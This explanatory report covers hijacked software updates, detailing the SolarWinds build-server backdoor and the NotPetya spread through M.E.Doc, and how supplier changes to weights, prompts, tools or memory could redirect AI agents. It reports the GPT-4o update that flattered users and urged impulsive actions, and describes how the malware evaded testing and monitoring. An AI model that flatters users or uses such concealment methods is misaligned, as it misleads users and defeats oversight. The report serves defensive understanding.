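# Software update channels hijacked to deliver malicious code, and what this implies for AI agents a supplier can rewrite

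## How software updates work and where they can be tampered with

A software update is a change that a supplier, such as a company or a group of volunteers, makes to a program that people already use. The change may close a security hole, fix a fault, or add or remove a feature. It reaches users' copies of the program through an update channel, which is made up of the people, machines and files involved in delivering it. In a hijacked update, a malicious change arrives through a channel that users have good reason to trust, so the usual advice to avoid suspicious downloads does not help them.

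*Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists hijacked updates among the common techniques for attacking many organisations through one shared supplier. One example it gives is the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which Russian hackers spread destructive malware through Ukrainian tax software and disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare far beyond Ukraine. AI products also have update channels, through which the company behind an assistant can alter its behaviour for every user at once. If the assistant also works as an agent, reading users' mail or spending their money, such a change can affect whose interests its actions serve.

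### From a programmer's change to a running program

Suppose a programmer at a small company fixes a bug that makes its note-taking program lose text. The programmer edits the source code, the human-readable form of the program, and submits the edit to a shared repository. Users are trusting the programmers, their reviewers and the machine that hosts the repository. Anyone who can write to the repository can add malicious code to the program, whether or not they are authorised to make changes. SLSA, an industry specification for securing each step between source code and user, cites an example of each. A contractor with repository access at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. An outsider broke into the code server of PHP, a programming language project, and inserted two malicious changes. Most programs also include components that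 other people wrote, and each component can be tampered with during its own development and distribution.

A build server then turns the source code into the program that users install. Users have to trust that server, its administrators and all the software running on it. An attacker can add code during the build without changing the source, so a reviewer who reads every line of the source will find nothing wrong. Attackers used this method to plant a backdoor (hidden functionality that gives an outsider access) in SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product.

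Next the company signs the finished file with a secret key. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the developer who submits code, the signer who guards the key, and the verifier, usually software on the user's machine. The signer has to confirm that whoever submits a file is authorised to do so, and some organisations require two or more people to approve. An attacker who copies the key can sign anything, and one who cannot reach it may still get a malicious file signed by adding it to the queue for signature.

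The signed file goes to a download server, often with copies, called mirrors, on machines that other organisations run. Anyone who has the passwords to that storage can replace the file. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a tool that measures how thoroughly programmers have tested their code. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which Codecov's customers downloaded directly. In another case, a researcher set up mirrors of several popular software collections and could have served malicious packages from them.

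An installed program finds its update through a manifest, a small file that specifies which version to fetch and from where. Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, publishes a sample manifest that lists a version number (110.0.5478.0), a download address, the file's size (89,150,504 bytes), a hash that identifies the file's exact contents, and the name of the program to run after the download. An attacker who can rewrite an unprotected manifest can point updaters to a different file and supply a matching hash.

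An attacker can also tamper with updates without supplying anything malicious. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from an open-source project that designs protections for update systems, describes a rollback attack, in which the attacker offers an old version with a known security hole and exploits it later. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting files the machine already has, so the user never receives the fix.

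The last steps happen on the user's machine. In the protocol that Chromium documents, the updater sends a list of installed programs to a control server, downloads whatever the reply specifies, runs the installer and reports the outcome. Users trust the updater to check what it downloads, and they trust the list of acceptable keys stored alongside it. An updater that skips the check will install whatever it receives, and anyone who replaces the updater can decide what counts as genuine from then on. Installation adds few new people to trust, but tampering at any earlier point takes effect here, because the installer runs with whatever rights the updater passes to it.

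### What hashes, signatures and encryption prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Chromium's manifest, turns an update containing only the word "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba and ends 9824. For "Hello", with a capital, the value begins 185f8db3 and ends 1969. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so an updater that has the right hash can detect any alteration. But if an attacker can alter both the file and the page that lists its hash, they can make the two match, and the check will pass.

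Code signing addresses this with a pair of keys. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* describes a process in which the publisher computes the file's hash, transforms it with a private key and sends the result with the file. The recipient then hashes the received file, reverses the publisher's transformation with the matching public key, and compares the two hashes.

Toy numbers make this easy to follow on paper. Keep only the last digit of each hash: 4 for "hello" and 9 for "Hello". Let the private key be 7 and the public key 3, with 33 as a shared divisor. To sign "hello", the publisher raises 4 to the seventh power, which is 16,384, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The remainder is 16, and that is the signature. The updater knows only the 3 and the 33. It cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, the digit it expected. If somebody swaps in "Hello"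 along the way, the updater computes a 9 from the file and a 4 from the signature, and rejects the update. (In real keys the divisor commonly runs to about 600 digits, which puts the private key out of reach of anyone who knows only the public one.)

An attacker who has stolen the private key, or has slipped "Hello" into the company's signing queue, can get a valid signature for it. To sign, 9 is raised to the seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 15. To check the signature, 15 is cubed, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the numbers match. This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the file does when it runs. A valid signature therefore proves which key holder issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless.

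Microsoft says that Authenticode, its signing format for Windows, "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". The company's advice on key storage, *Importance of protecting Authenticode signing keys*, warns that malware signed with a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate publisher. A certification authority checks identity by confirming that a key belongs to a particular company, but this does not show that the company's code is safe. Microsoft's proposed criteria also asked publishers to pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, to be harmful.

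An encrypted connection only stops someone on the network between the download server and the user from reading or changing the data. It does not help if the file on the server is already malicious. In addition to encryption, Chromium uses a separate protocol that protects the integrity of the update check even if the encrypted connection fails. The reply to that check includes a hash, which exposes a substituted download. If a system depends on a single key, stealing that key exposes every user, so The Update Framework recommends requiring signatures from several keys and letting trust expire unless someone renews it.

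### Why updates install themselves

Suppliers have good reasons to install updates without asking users. Many updates fix security holes, attackers can often find the hole by studying the fix, and people put off installing updates. Chrome's updater therefore works in the background and checks for new versions every five hours, according to Omaha Consulting's *Chromium Updater ("Omaha 4") Tutorial* (2025). Companies that manage their own computers can switch off updates for individual programs, but under Chromium's specification they cannot switch off updates to the updater itself.

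An updater needs administrator rights to replace a program that every user of a computer shares, and those rights also let it change almost anything else on the machine. Some products, such as antivirus, IT management and remote access software, also need these rights for their ordinary work, according to CISA. These products usually run on every machine in an organisation, including the servers that control the others. CISA also observes that even products able to run with fewer rights often request more during installation, and that customers tend to accept without looking further.

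An update channel can be used for both repair and sabotage because it can replace working code on a very large number of machines within hours, with full rights and without asking anyone. A supplier cannot build a channel that carries only improvements, because the channel can check only where a change came from, not whether it is harmful. NIST, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *Software supply chain attacks are rife*, attributes the success of these attacks to the "significant amount of implicit trust" in legitimate channels. Cutting off the channel is also unsafe. CISA points out that attackers can gain by blocking an update, since the customer then stays open to malware that the update would have stopped.

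### Three routes for an attacker

MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, sorts cases by what was altered: the source code, the distribution mechanism or the finished release. Sorting by the attacker's position is more useful for judging defences, because the same malicious line of source code may come from an intruder or from a programmer employed to work on that code.

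*Tampering with the build* means changing the program inside the supplier's own production process, before it is signed. The supplier then unknowingly signs and ships the malicious version. MITRE ATT&CK records a case at 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, in which one compromised product led to another. Attackers first compromised a discontinued trading application, which somebody downloaded and ran inside 3CX's network. The attackers used that access to alter the systems that built 3CX's product for Windows and macOS, which carried the malicious code to 3CX's customers.

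In *tampering with delivery*, the attacker leaves the supplier's genuine file unchanged but interferes with the manifest, the download server or the network so that users receive a different file. A proper signature check would reject a simple substitute, so the attacker needs a stolen key or an updater that checks signatures badly or not at all. The attacker can also send the malicious file to only a few chosen users, while everyone else gets the genuine one and has nothing to report.

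*Abuse of legitimate publishing authority* can happen without any break-in, when someone with the right to release the program releases something harmful. The signature is valid, the build server follows its instructions, and the download server offers the intended file. SLSA puts organisations that intentionally produce malicious software outside its scope, and it offers no remedy when their products are closed-source. Its example is SpySheriff, which posed as an anti-spyware product and was itself malicious. A maintainer is someone with authority to approve changes to an open-source project and publish its releases. If a thief steals a maintainer's login, the project has suffered a break-in, but the result on the user's machine looks the same as if an insider had published the malicious release.

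These categories overlap, and CISA notes that attackers often combine techniques, but the distinctions still matter for choosing defences. Independently rebuilding a program and publicly logging its releases can expose an altered build or a substituted file, but these measures do much less against a supplier who openly ships malicious code to everyone.

### What a supplier can change in an AI agent

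An AI agent is an AI model plus the software that lets it act for a user. It has more changeable parts than a note-taking program does, and several of them are not program code in the usual sense.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and further training changes them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a retrained version of its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One suspected cause was an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. This was not an attack, but it shows that a modest adjustment in training can shift a model's tendencies in ways its makers did not intend. One such change can also reach many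 people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the supplier gives the model before the user's words. It is much quicker to change than the weights. OpenAI completed the faulty rollout on a Friday, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about a day. OpenAI delivered the faulty update and both repairs through the same channel. Small edits to the system prompt can also affect performance. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep its messages under a set length by adding an instruction to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed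 a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. A supplier can add, remove or change a tool so that the same decision by the same model has a different result. Stored memory holds notes from earlier sessions, which the software feeds back to the model. Changing those notes could alter how the agent treats one user without affecting any other user's agent.

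An ordinary program surrounds all of this, assembling the model's input and setting how much reasoning it does before answering. Anthropic's report covers two faults at this level, neither of which involved a change to the weights. One was a lower default for reasoning effort, and the other was a bug that, after an hour of inactivity, began discarding the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

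How part of an agent changes depends on where it is kept. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, it can replace the weights and the system prompt there without the user installing anything. It can change the memory it stores and the tools it hosts in the same way. Downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces the file, and an agent's program on a laptop changes through the ordinary updates described above. Many products combine local and hosted parts. Claude Code, for example, runs on the user's machine but calls a model on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic delivered the fix for the reasoning bug in a numbered release of the program.

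Users cannot apply the checks on files to the parts of an agent that run on the server. They receive no file to hash, have no signature to verify and cannot keep the old version. The encrypted connection confirms only that the answers come from the supplier's machines. Users may have to infer a change from the agent's behaviour, which is hard even for the supplier. When OpenAI tested one update before launch, the results mostly looked good, although some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

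## How malicious code was built into SolarWinds Orion

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of programs that organisations use to monitor and manage their internal networks. Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used it, according to Krebs on Security (2021). For several months in 2020, SolarWinds sent customers updates that contained a backdoor and carried the company's valid signature. Intruders had added the backdoor on the company's build server, so it did not appear in the company's stored source code.

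Investigators named the two main pieces of malware SUNSPOT and SUNBURST. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build server and inserted SUNBURST, a backdoor, into Orion, which customers then installed.

### From the first intrusion to the signed update

As the investigation went on, the known start of the attack moved earlier. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs on Security gives the day as 4 September. By May, the company had found that the intruders compromised credentials and maintained access to its development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, according to *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, so they were inside by about January 2019.

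The attackers used the time for research. They read certain employees' email, and they created and moved files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products. By the time they wrote SUNSPOT, they understood how the company built Orion.

In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into an Orion build. That month's release contained changes that seem to have had no other purpose, and SolarWinds shipped it to customers without noticing them. The intruders then knew that they could get altered code to customers undetected.

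The working version followed four months later. Investigators recovered a copy of SUNSPOT with a build timestamp of 20 February 2020, the date from which SolarWinds says the tool was inserting SUNBURST into Orion. SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June, including one update with a signature dated 24 March. In June the intruders, still undetected, removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. The code remained in the copies that customers had already installed, but the removal left less for anyone at SolarWinds to find.

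### One file swapped during the build

CrowdStrike, a security company that worked for SolarWinds on the investigation, analyzed SUNSPOT. According to its report, *SUNSPOT*, the tool started whenever the build server did. Every second, it searched the running programs for the Microsoft build tool that SolarWinds used. When it found the build tool running, SUNSPOT checked whether the job was Orion. SolarWinds found SUNBURST in none of its more than 70 other products.

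If the job was to build Orion, SUNSPOT backed up one source file and replaced it with a backdoored version under the same name. The compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, then processed the altered file along with the others. Once the build tool had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

A failed build was the main danger for the intruders, because programmers investigate failed builds. SUNSPOT therefore carried two hashes, one of the original file it expected to find and one of the replacement. It did not replace the file if either hash didn't match, which would happen if a SolarWinds programmer had edited the original or the replacement had not decrypted properly. Updaters use the same kind of check to protect users from corrupted downloads.

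CrowdStrike found other such precautions. The intruders surrounded their additions with instructions that switched off compiler warnings, to keep anything odd out of the build logs. They also built in a way to make SUNSPOT finish its current task and quit, since killing it halfway through a swap could have broken the build. The backdoor's source code contained no programmers' comments and only generic names, so they had probably cleaned it beforehand.

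SolarWinds says the intruders never modified its source code repository, so a review of the stored code would not have exposed them. The finished program contained the backdoor, and SolarWinds signed it as usual. To find the backdoor, someone had to reverse-engineer the finished program or compare it with what the stored source should have produced.

### What SUNBURST did on customers' machines

The SUNBURST backdoor was part of an Orion plug-in that Orion loaded during normal operation. FireEye, a security company, was an Orion customer and a victim of the attack. It published the first analysis of the backdoor in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), and a fuller one eleven days later.

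Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) explain in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that the backdoor checked the date on its own file and stayed inactive until 12 to 14 days after that date, with the exact threshold chosen at random. It also stopped if the machine did not belong to an organisation's centrally managed Windows network. An IT department that tested the update for a week, or on an isolated machine, would have seen Orion behaving as usual.

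SUNBURST also would not run on networks with certain names, which Eckels and colleagues suspect were SolarWinds' own internal networks. If so, it would have stayed inactive where programmers knew Orion best. It searched for security software and for tools analysts use to study malware. If it found certain programs, it paused and tried again later. It tried to disable some security services by changing a setting that took effect when the machine next restarted. Eckels and colleagues believe these checks helped the backdoor escape notice for seven months.

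SUNBURST then made contact with the intruders, beginning with a lookup of an internet address, which is something computers do all day long. The name it looked up contained the name of the victim's network in encoded form, so the intruders could see which organisation they had reached before they did anything there. Their server's reply set the mode of that copy:

- In passive mode, the backdoor went on checking in, sometimes at intervals of up to nine hours.
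- In active mode, it connected to another server and took orders. It could list and transfer files, run programs, change settings and restart the machine.
- In disabled mode, it shut down for good.

The intruders could put the backdoor into disabled mode at organisations that did not interest them or where they had finished. In active mode, its messages imitated those that Orion sends to SolarWinds, so an administrator watching the network would have seen what looked like Orion traffic.

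A second stage is further malware that attackers send to only some of the machines that received their first malicious code. In at least one case, FireEye saw SUNBURST deliver a second stage that existed only in the machine's memory. FireEye named it TEARDROP and believes it was used to start a customised version of Beacon, a remote-control tool sold for security testing. After that, the intruders preferred to log in with stolen passwords like ordinary employees, and they removed their backdoors once they had this access. A victim who deleted Orion could therefore still have intruders on the network. CISA warned that getting them out would be "highly complex and challenging".

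### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

According to SolarWinds' records, 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions. Press coverage often gave this as the number of victims, a mistake the company has complained about. Some of those customers never installed the software, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not reach its operators. SolarWinds believes that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the intruders' server. The company estimated from a sample of the address lookups that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST.

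The US government arrived at a similar figure. On 17 February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Officials had previously said only that "fewer than 10" agencies were compromised. Fox (2021) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, that the intruders had complete access to the compromised organisations' files and email. A month later, officials still put the number of agencies at nine in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021).

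SolarWinds describes its estimate of "fewer than 100" customers as consistent with the government's count of nine agencies and 100 companies. The two roughly agree, though the government's figure is slightly higher. It may include organisations that the intruders entered by another route, since CISA described the hijacked update as only one of the campaign's ways in. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, so the rough agreement is more reassuring than its estimate alone.

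In April, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) reported that the attack had given the intruders the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. Because this figure measures what they could have done, it is the better guide to the power that the update channel gave them. Every customer who downloaded an affected version received the backdoor, and the intruders decided afterwards which of them to pursue.

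The damage can still be large when the list of victims is short. The investigative news outlet ProPublica reports that the agencies that lost intelligence to the intruders included the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

### How FireEye found the backdoor

The discovery began in late November 2020, when FireEye's security staff received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often register new phones when a popular model comes out, but the staff checked and learned that this employee had not registered the second phone. FireEye's chief executive gave this account to two committees of the House of Representatives (Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*).

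More than 100 employees investigated and found that the intruders had taken tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. Mandia told a Senate committee that the intruders had entered the network repeatedly over several months, staying only a few hours at a time and sometimes leaving a week between visits (Urgent Communications, *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*). FireEye announced the break-in on 8 December, before it knew how the intruders had got in.

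After the announcement, FireEye's investigators followed virtually every lead they had on that question, which led them to one of the company's SolarWinds servers. They decompiled the entire Orion platform, converting the finished program back into a form people can read, and searched it for hidden code. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, FireEye's incident response arm, said in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) that they went through 50,000 lines of code. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

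FireEye also found a way to trigger the backdoor's built-in disabled mode, and did so with Microsoft and GoDaddy, which registers internet addresses. This kill switch made SUNBURST much harder, perhaps impossible, to use, but it could not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

In this account, FireEye found the malicious code by working backwards from a suspicious login, not through any check on the update itself. It had staff who could reverse-engineer a large commercial program, which few of Orion's customers could have done. According to Mandia, most victims did not know anything was wrong until the police or a business partner told them.

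SolarWinds later found two earlier incidents in its customer support records that it thinks may have been related to SUNBURST. In one, it investigated suspicious activity with the customer and two outside security firms, and none of them found the cause. In the other, in November 2020, shortly before FireEye's discovery, SolarWinds again did not find the backdoor. It was still examining both incidents when it disclosed them, so they may turn out to be unconnected. If the first was related, SolarWinds and two security firms examined the effects of a hijacked update without tracing them to the signed program.

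### Attribution, and what the investigators could not establish

The companies that analysed the malware were careful about naming a culprit. CrowdStrike named nobody, and SolarWinds said in January 2021 that it had not independently verified who was responsible. FireEye concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, cited the intruders' unfamiliar combination of techniques and their interest in specific people and information, "as if following collection requirements".

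On 15 April 2021, the US government blamed the attack on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The White House said US intelligence agencies had high confidence in this, and it expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission in the same announcement. In May 2022, a note on FireEye's original report attributed the activity to APT29, a name security companies use for the SVR's hackers. The public technical reports explain in detail how the attack worked, but readers have to rely mostly on the judgement of intelligence agencies for who carried it out.

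The evidence for SUNBURST is very strong because the backdoor was in a file that thousands of customers had downloaded, so outsiders could examine it. FireEye could find it without SolarWinds' help, and outside researchers later decoded parts of it themselves. SUNSPOT was on a server inside SolarWinds that only the company, its contractors and the authorities could inspect. But it contained source code for a backdoor, and CrowdStrike found that this code closely matched a decompiled copy of the Orion that customers had received. CrowdStrike also ran SUNSPOT in a test environment. Together, these findings leave little doubt about how the backdoor got into Orion.

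SolarWinds does not know exactly when or how the intruders first got in. Its investigators narrowed the likely routes to three without ruling out others: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or an employee deceived by a fraudulent email or similar trick. They also could not recover the contents of the files that they think held source code. Logs can date an intrusion only as far back as the surviving traces, which is one reason to treat January 2019 as the latest likely date of entry and not as the first day of the attack. A build timestamp is even weaker evidence because whoever makes a program can falsify it, and CrowdStrike writes only that SUNSPOT was "likely" built on the date it bears.

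SolarWinds paid for the inquiry into the attack, which matters most when judging whether it could have kept the intruders out. It worked with its law firm, DLA Piper, CrowdStrike and the accounting firm KPMG, and published the results while expecting lawsuits and regulators' investigations. In its statements, the company emphasized how sophisticated the attack was. The attack may well have been sophisticated, but a company in that position would want customers and courts to believe so, and even a skilled attacker can get in through a weak password.

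In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) alleged that they had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security practices. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the two sides announced an agreement to settle in July 2025. On 20 November the SEC filed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means that it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) described this as an exercise of the agency's discretion. The dismissal did not resolve whether the allegations were true.

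The government had also planned a public inquiry. In May 2021 President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board and ordered it to investigate SolarWinds first, but ProPublica found that it never did. The board's chair, Rob Silvers, said that others had already studied the attack closely. The National Security Council reviewed the attack, but its review remains secret. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), but it dealt with the government's response.

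ProPublica also reported that the intruders had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product that Microsoft had long known about and refused to address. SolarWinds' investigators had been hired to explain what happened at SolarWinds, and no government body has publicly examined Microsoft's part in the attack.

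## How NotPetya spread through updates to M.E.Doc

The SolarWinds intruders spied on only a small share of the organisations they could reach. Three years earlier, the attackers behind NotPetya had destroyed data indiscriminately. Their malware entered Ukrainian companies on 27 June 2017 through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program. Within hours it had reached an American hospital group through another organisation's network.

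### A tax program that firms could hardly refuse

Ukrainian companies use M.E.Doc to prepare invoices and tax reports and send them to the authorities. Its maker in 2017 was Intellect Service, a family-run firm. Fortune (2017) reported that 80% of Ukrainian companies used the program and that it ran on around 1 million computers. The supplier's own count was also around 1 million, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *M.E.Doc developer signs agreement with SBU on countering cyberattack threats* (2018). Many accounts repeat the 80% figure without explaining where it came from, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

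Ukrainian law obliged firms to use tax software like M.E.Doc, but they had a choice of products. *Pirates without Borders*, a 2020 study by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, therefore seems to overstate the requirement when it says the government made all vendors in the country use M.E.Doc for tax reporting. *Software market analysis for preparing records and reporting*, by Horodyskyi and Hrabchuk, compared eight products. The choice was narrower than that number suggests, because two of them, M.E.Doc and SOTA, later appeared in the same company's portfolio. M.E.Doc also let firms exchange messages and documents, which probably gave them a reason to use the same program as their trading partners.

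Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine had to file there too. The New Jersey drug maker Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. That server checked for updates automatically, according to the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

### The backdoor in three updates

The Slovak security company ESET (2017) examined every M.E.Doc update released in 2017 up to the attack. It found a backdoor in at least three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The four updates between 24 April and 10 May and the seven between 17 May and 21 June did not contain the backdoor.

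The attackers added their code to a genuine 5-megabyte component of M.E.Doc. ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have done this without the program's source code. Unlike in the SolarWinds case, the public reports do not establish whether the attackers altered the source code, the build or the finished component.

M.E.Doc's update check started the backdoor. The backdoor first collected EDRPOU numbers, identifiers much like tax numbers that every organisation doing business in Ukraine must have. One copy of M.E.Doc can handle the accounts of several firms, so the backdoor took every number it found. The attackers could use these numbers to tell exactly whose computer they had reached. The backdoor also took email settings, including usernames and passwords.

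The backdoor sent this information to the supplier's real update server, inside requests that otherwise looked like ordinary update checks. The replies could contain instructions to run commands, copy files from the machine, or save and start a new program. This was a better disguise than SUNBURST's imitation of Orion traffic, because M.E.Doc really was connecting to its supplier's server, as it did every day.

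The attackers seem to have used the backdoor for ransomware once before, in May. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. On 18 May, three days after the second backdoored update, ransomware called XData appeared, mostly in Ukraine. ESET plausibly attributes its limited spread to a clean update that Intellect Service released on 17 May, which replaced the backdoored component on most customers' machines before the attackers used it. If that is right, the supplier unknowingly blocked most of the attack with a routine release, and the attackers could tamper with some releases but did not control the release schedule.

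XData could have exposed the backdoor, because ESET's monitoring had shown the malware appearing on computers just after M.E.Doc ran. But so few machines were affected that ESET assumed someone had tricked users into opening a malicious message inside the program, as it later acknowledged in its first report on the June attack (ESET, 2017). The third backdoored update went out five weeks after the second.

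### Three hours of redirected traffic

ESET worked only from the files that customers had received, but Cisco Talos (2017), the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, examined the supplier's server. Intellect Service accepted Cisco's offer of help and gave its specialists access to logs, code and engineers. Two of the specialists arrived in Ukraine on the evening of 29 June.

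Talos found that someone had stolen an administrator's credentials. On the morning of 27 June, the intruder used them to log in to the update server and took full control of it. The intruder then edited the settings of its web server, the program that answers requests from customers' computers, so that it forwarded those requests to a machine the attackers controlled. Talos could not recover the edited settings because the attackers had restored the originals. It worked out the change from thousands of error messages that the server had logged when the attackers' machine failed to answer in time.

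The first of these errors came at 09:12 UTC and the last at 12:31 (just after noon to half past three in Kyiv). Talos, which also monitors many customers' computers, saw no newly infected organisations outside those hours. The attackers' machine was wiped the same evening.

Together, the two reports explain how NotPetya was delivered. By 27 June, customers who had installed the latest update already had a backdoor that checked the update server for commands every two minutes. For just over three hours, the attackers' machine answered instead, sending a command to save and run NotPetya. One of the commands ESET found in the backdoor matches how NotPetya started on the first infected computers. ESET had guessed that the attackers installed software on the update server to pick out requests from backdoored copies, but Talos found that they had forwarded the traffic to another machine.

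The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), gives the same account. It alleges that the attackers altered update files in April, May and June and rerouted traffic to a server in France on 27 June, from about 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time. It dates the last altered file to 21 June, a day earlier than ESET and Talos do. The hours are almost identical to those Talos found, but this may not be independent confirmation, because prosecutors thanked Talos for its help in the department's press release announcing the charges, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

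The server's logs showed the same forwarding on 22 June, but the logs for April and May no longer existed, so nobody outside the group knows what orders it sent in those months. ESET suspected that the attackers had also used M.E.Doc to install a separate backdoor on the networks of selected targets. ESET could not rule out further backdoors in M.E.Doc's full installation, which took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

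### How it reached firms that did not use M.E.Doc

Once NotPetya was running on one computer, it no longer needed the update channel and tried to copy itself to other machines on the same network. It exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, which worked only on machines without the fix. It also took passwords from the infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines with ordinary administrative tools. NotPetya could therefore infect fully updated machines using passwords taken from a single unpatched one.

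ESET found that companies affected by NotPetya outside Ukraine had private network links to branches or business partners there, and the malware spread through those links. It did not search the internet for victims. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered the malware and then saw infections in 64 other countries, according to KCUR (2017).

Merck's losses began with its server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in the company's worldwide network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. No administrator could have stepped in at that speed, so only defences already in place could help.

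According to the indictment, NotPetya reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another organisation's infected network, about two hours after the redirection in Kyiv began. The group had two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 other sites. Staff could not open patient histories or earlier laboratory results and had to repeat tests before operations. The systems used for surgery, cardiology and radiology were unavailable for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

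### A destroyer posing as ransomware

NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin and resembled Petya, a real ransomware program from the year before. Some victims paid within hours. But ransomware can make money only if its operators can restore the files, because victims stop paying once they hear that payment doesn't work. ESET found that NotPetya's operators had no way to supply a working key for the encrypted disk, and that the ransom screen would not have accepted one anyway.

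ESET attributed a few of the obstacles to recovering individual files to programming mistakes, but the damage to the part of the disk that starts the computer is harder to explain that way. In its first report on the malware, Cisco Talos (2017) found that NotPetya overwrote this area without saving a copy, and in some cases wiped it. Talos concluded with high confidence that the purpose was destruction. ESET noted that the same group had disguised a destructive attack as ransomware in December 2016, when it demanded about $250,000.

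By launching the attack, the attackers also gave up valuable access in one afternoon. Through M.E.Doc they could have run any program they liked inside most Ukrainian businesses, and they had the tax numbers to pick out specific ones. Talos judged, with moderate confidence, that they would not have given this up unless they had similar access to their most important targets or could easily get it.

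It is less clear whether the attackers meant to hit the rest of the world. ESET thought they had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. The victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft and the Russian steelmaker Evraz, which gives this view some support. But the indictment alleges that the attackers designed NotPetya to spread into connected networks and celebrated afterwards.

### What it cost

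The most reliable cost figures come from publicly traded companies, which have to tell investors about large losses. Crosignani and colleagues used company filings and press coverage to collect the costs reported by eight of these companies.

| Company | Reported cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and repairs |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Lost revenue at its subsidiary TNT Express, and repairs |
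| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and other exceptional costs |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, plus lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Losses from halted production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million for repairs |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Costs such as outside experts and substitute production |
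| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Costs before insurance |

These total about $1.8 billion. Not every figure in the table is an audited amount, although auditors check the annual accounts of companies like these. A company can produce invoices for new computers, but its figure for lost sales is its own estimate of what it would have sold without the attack.

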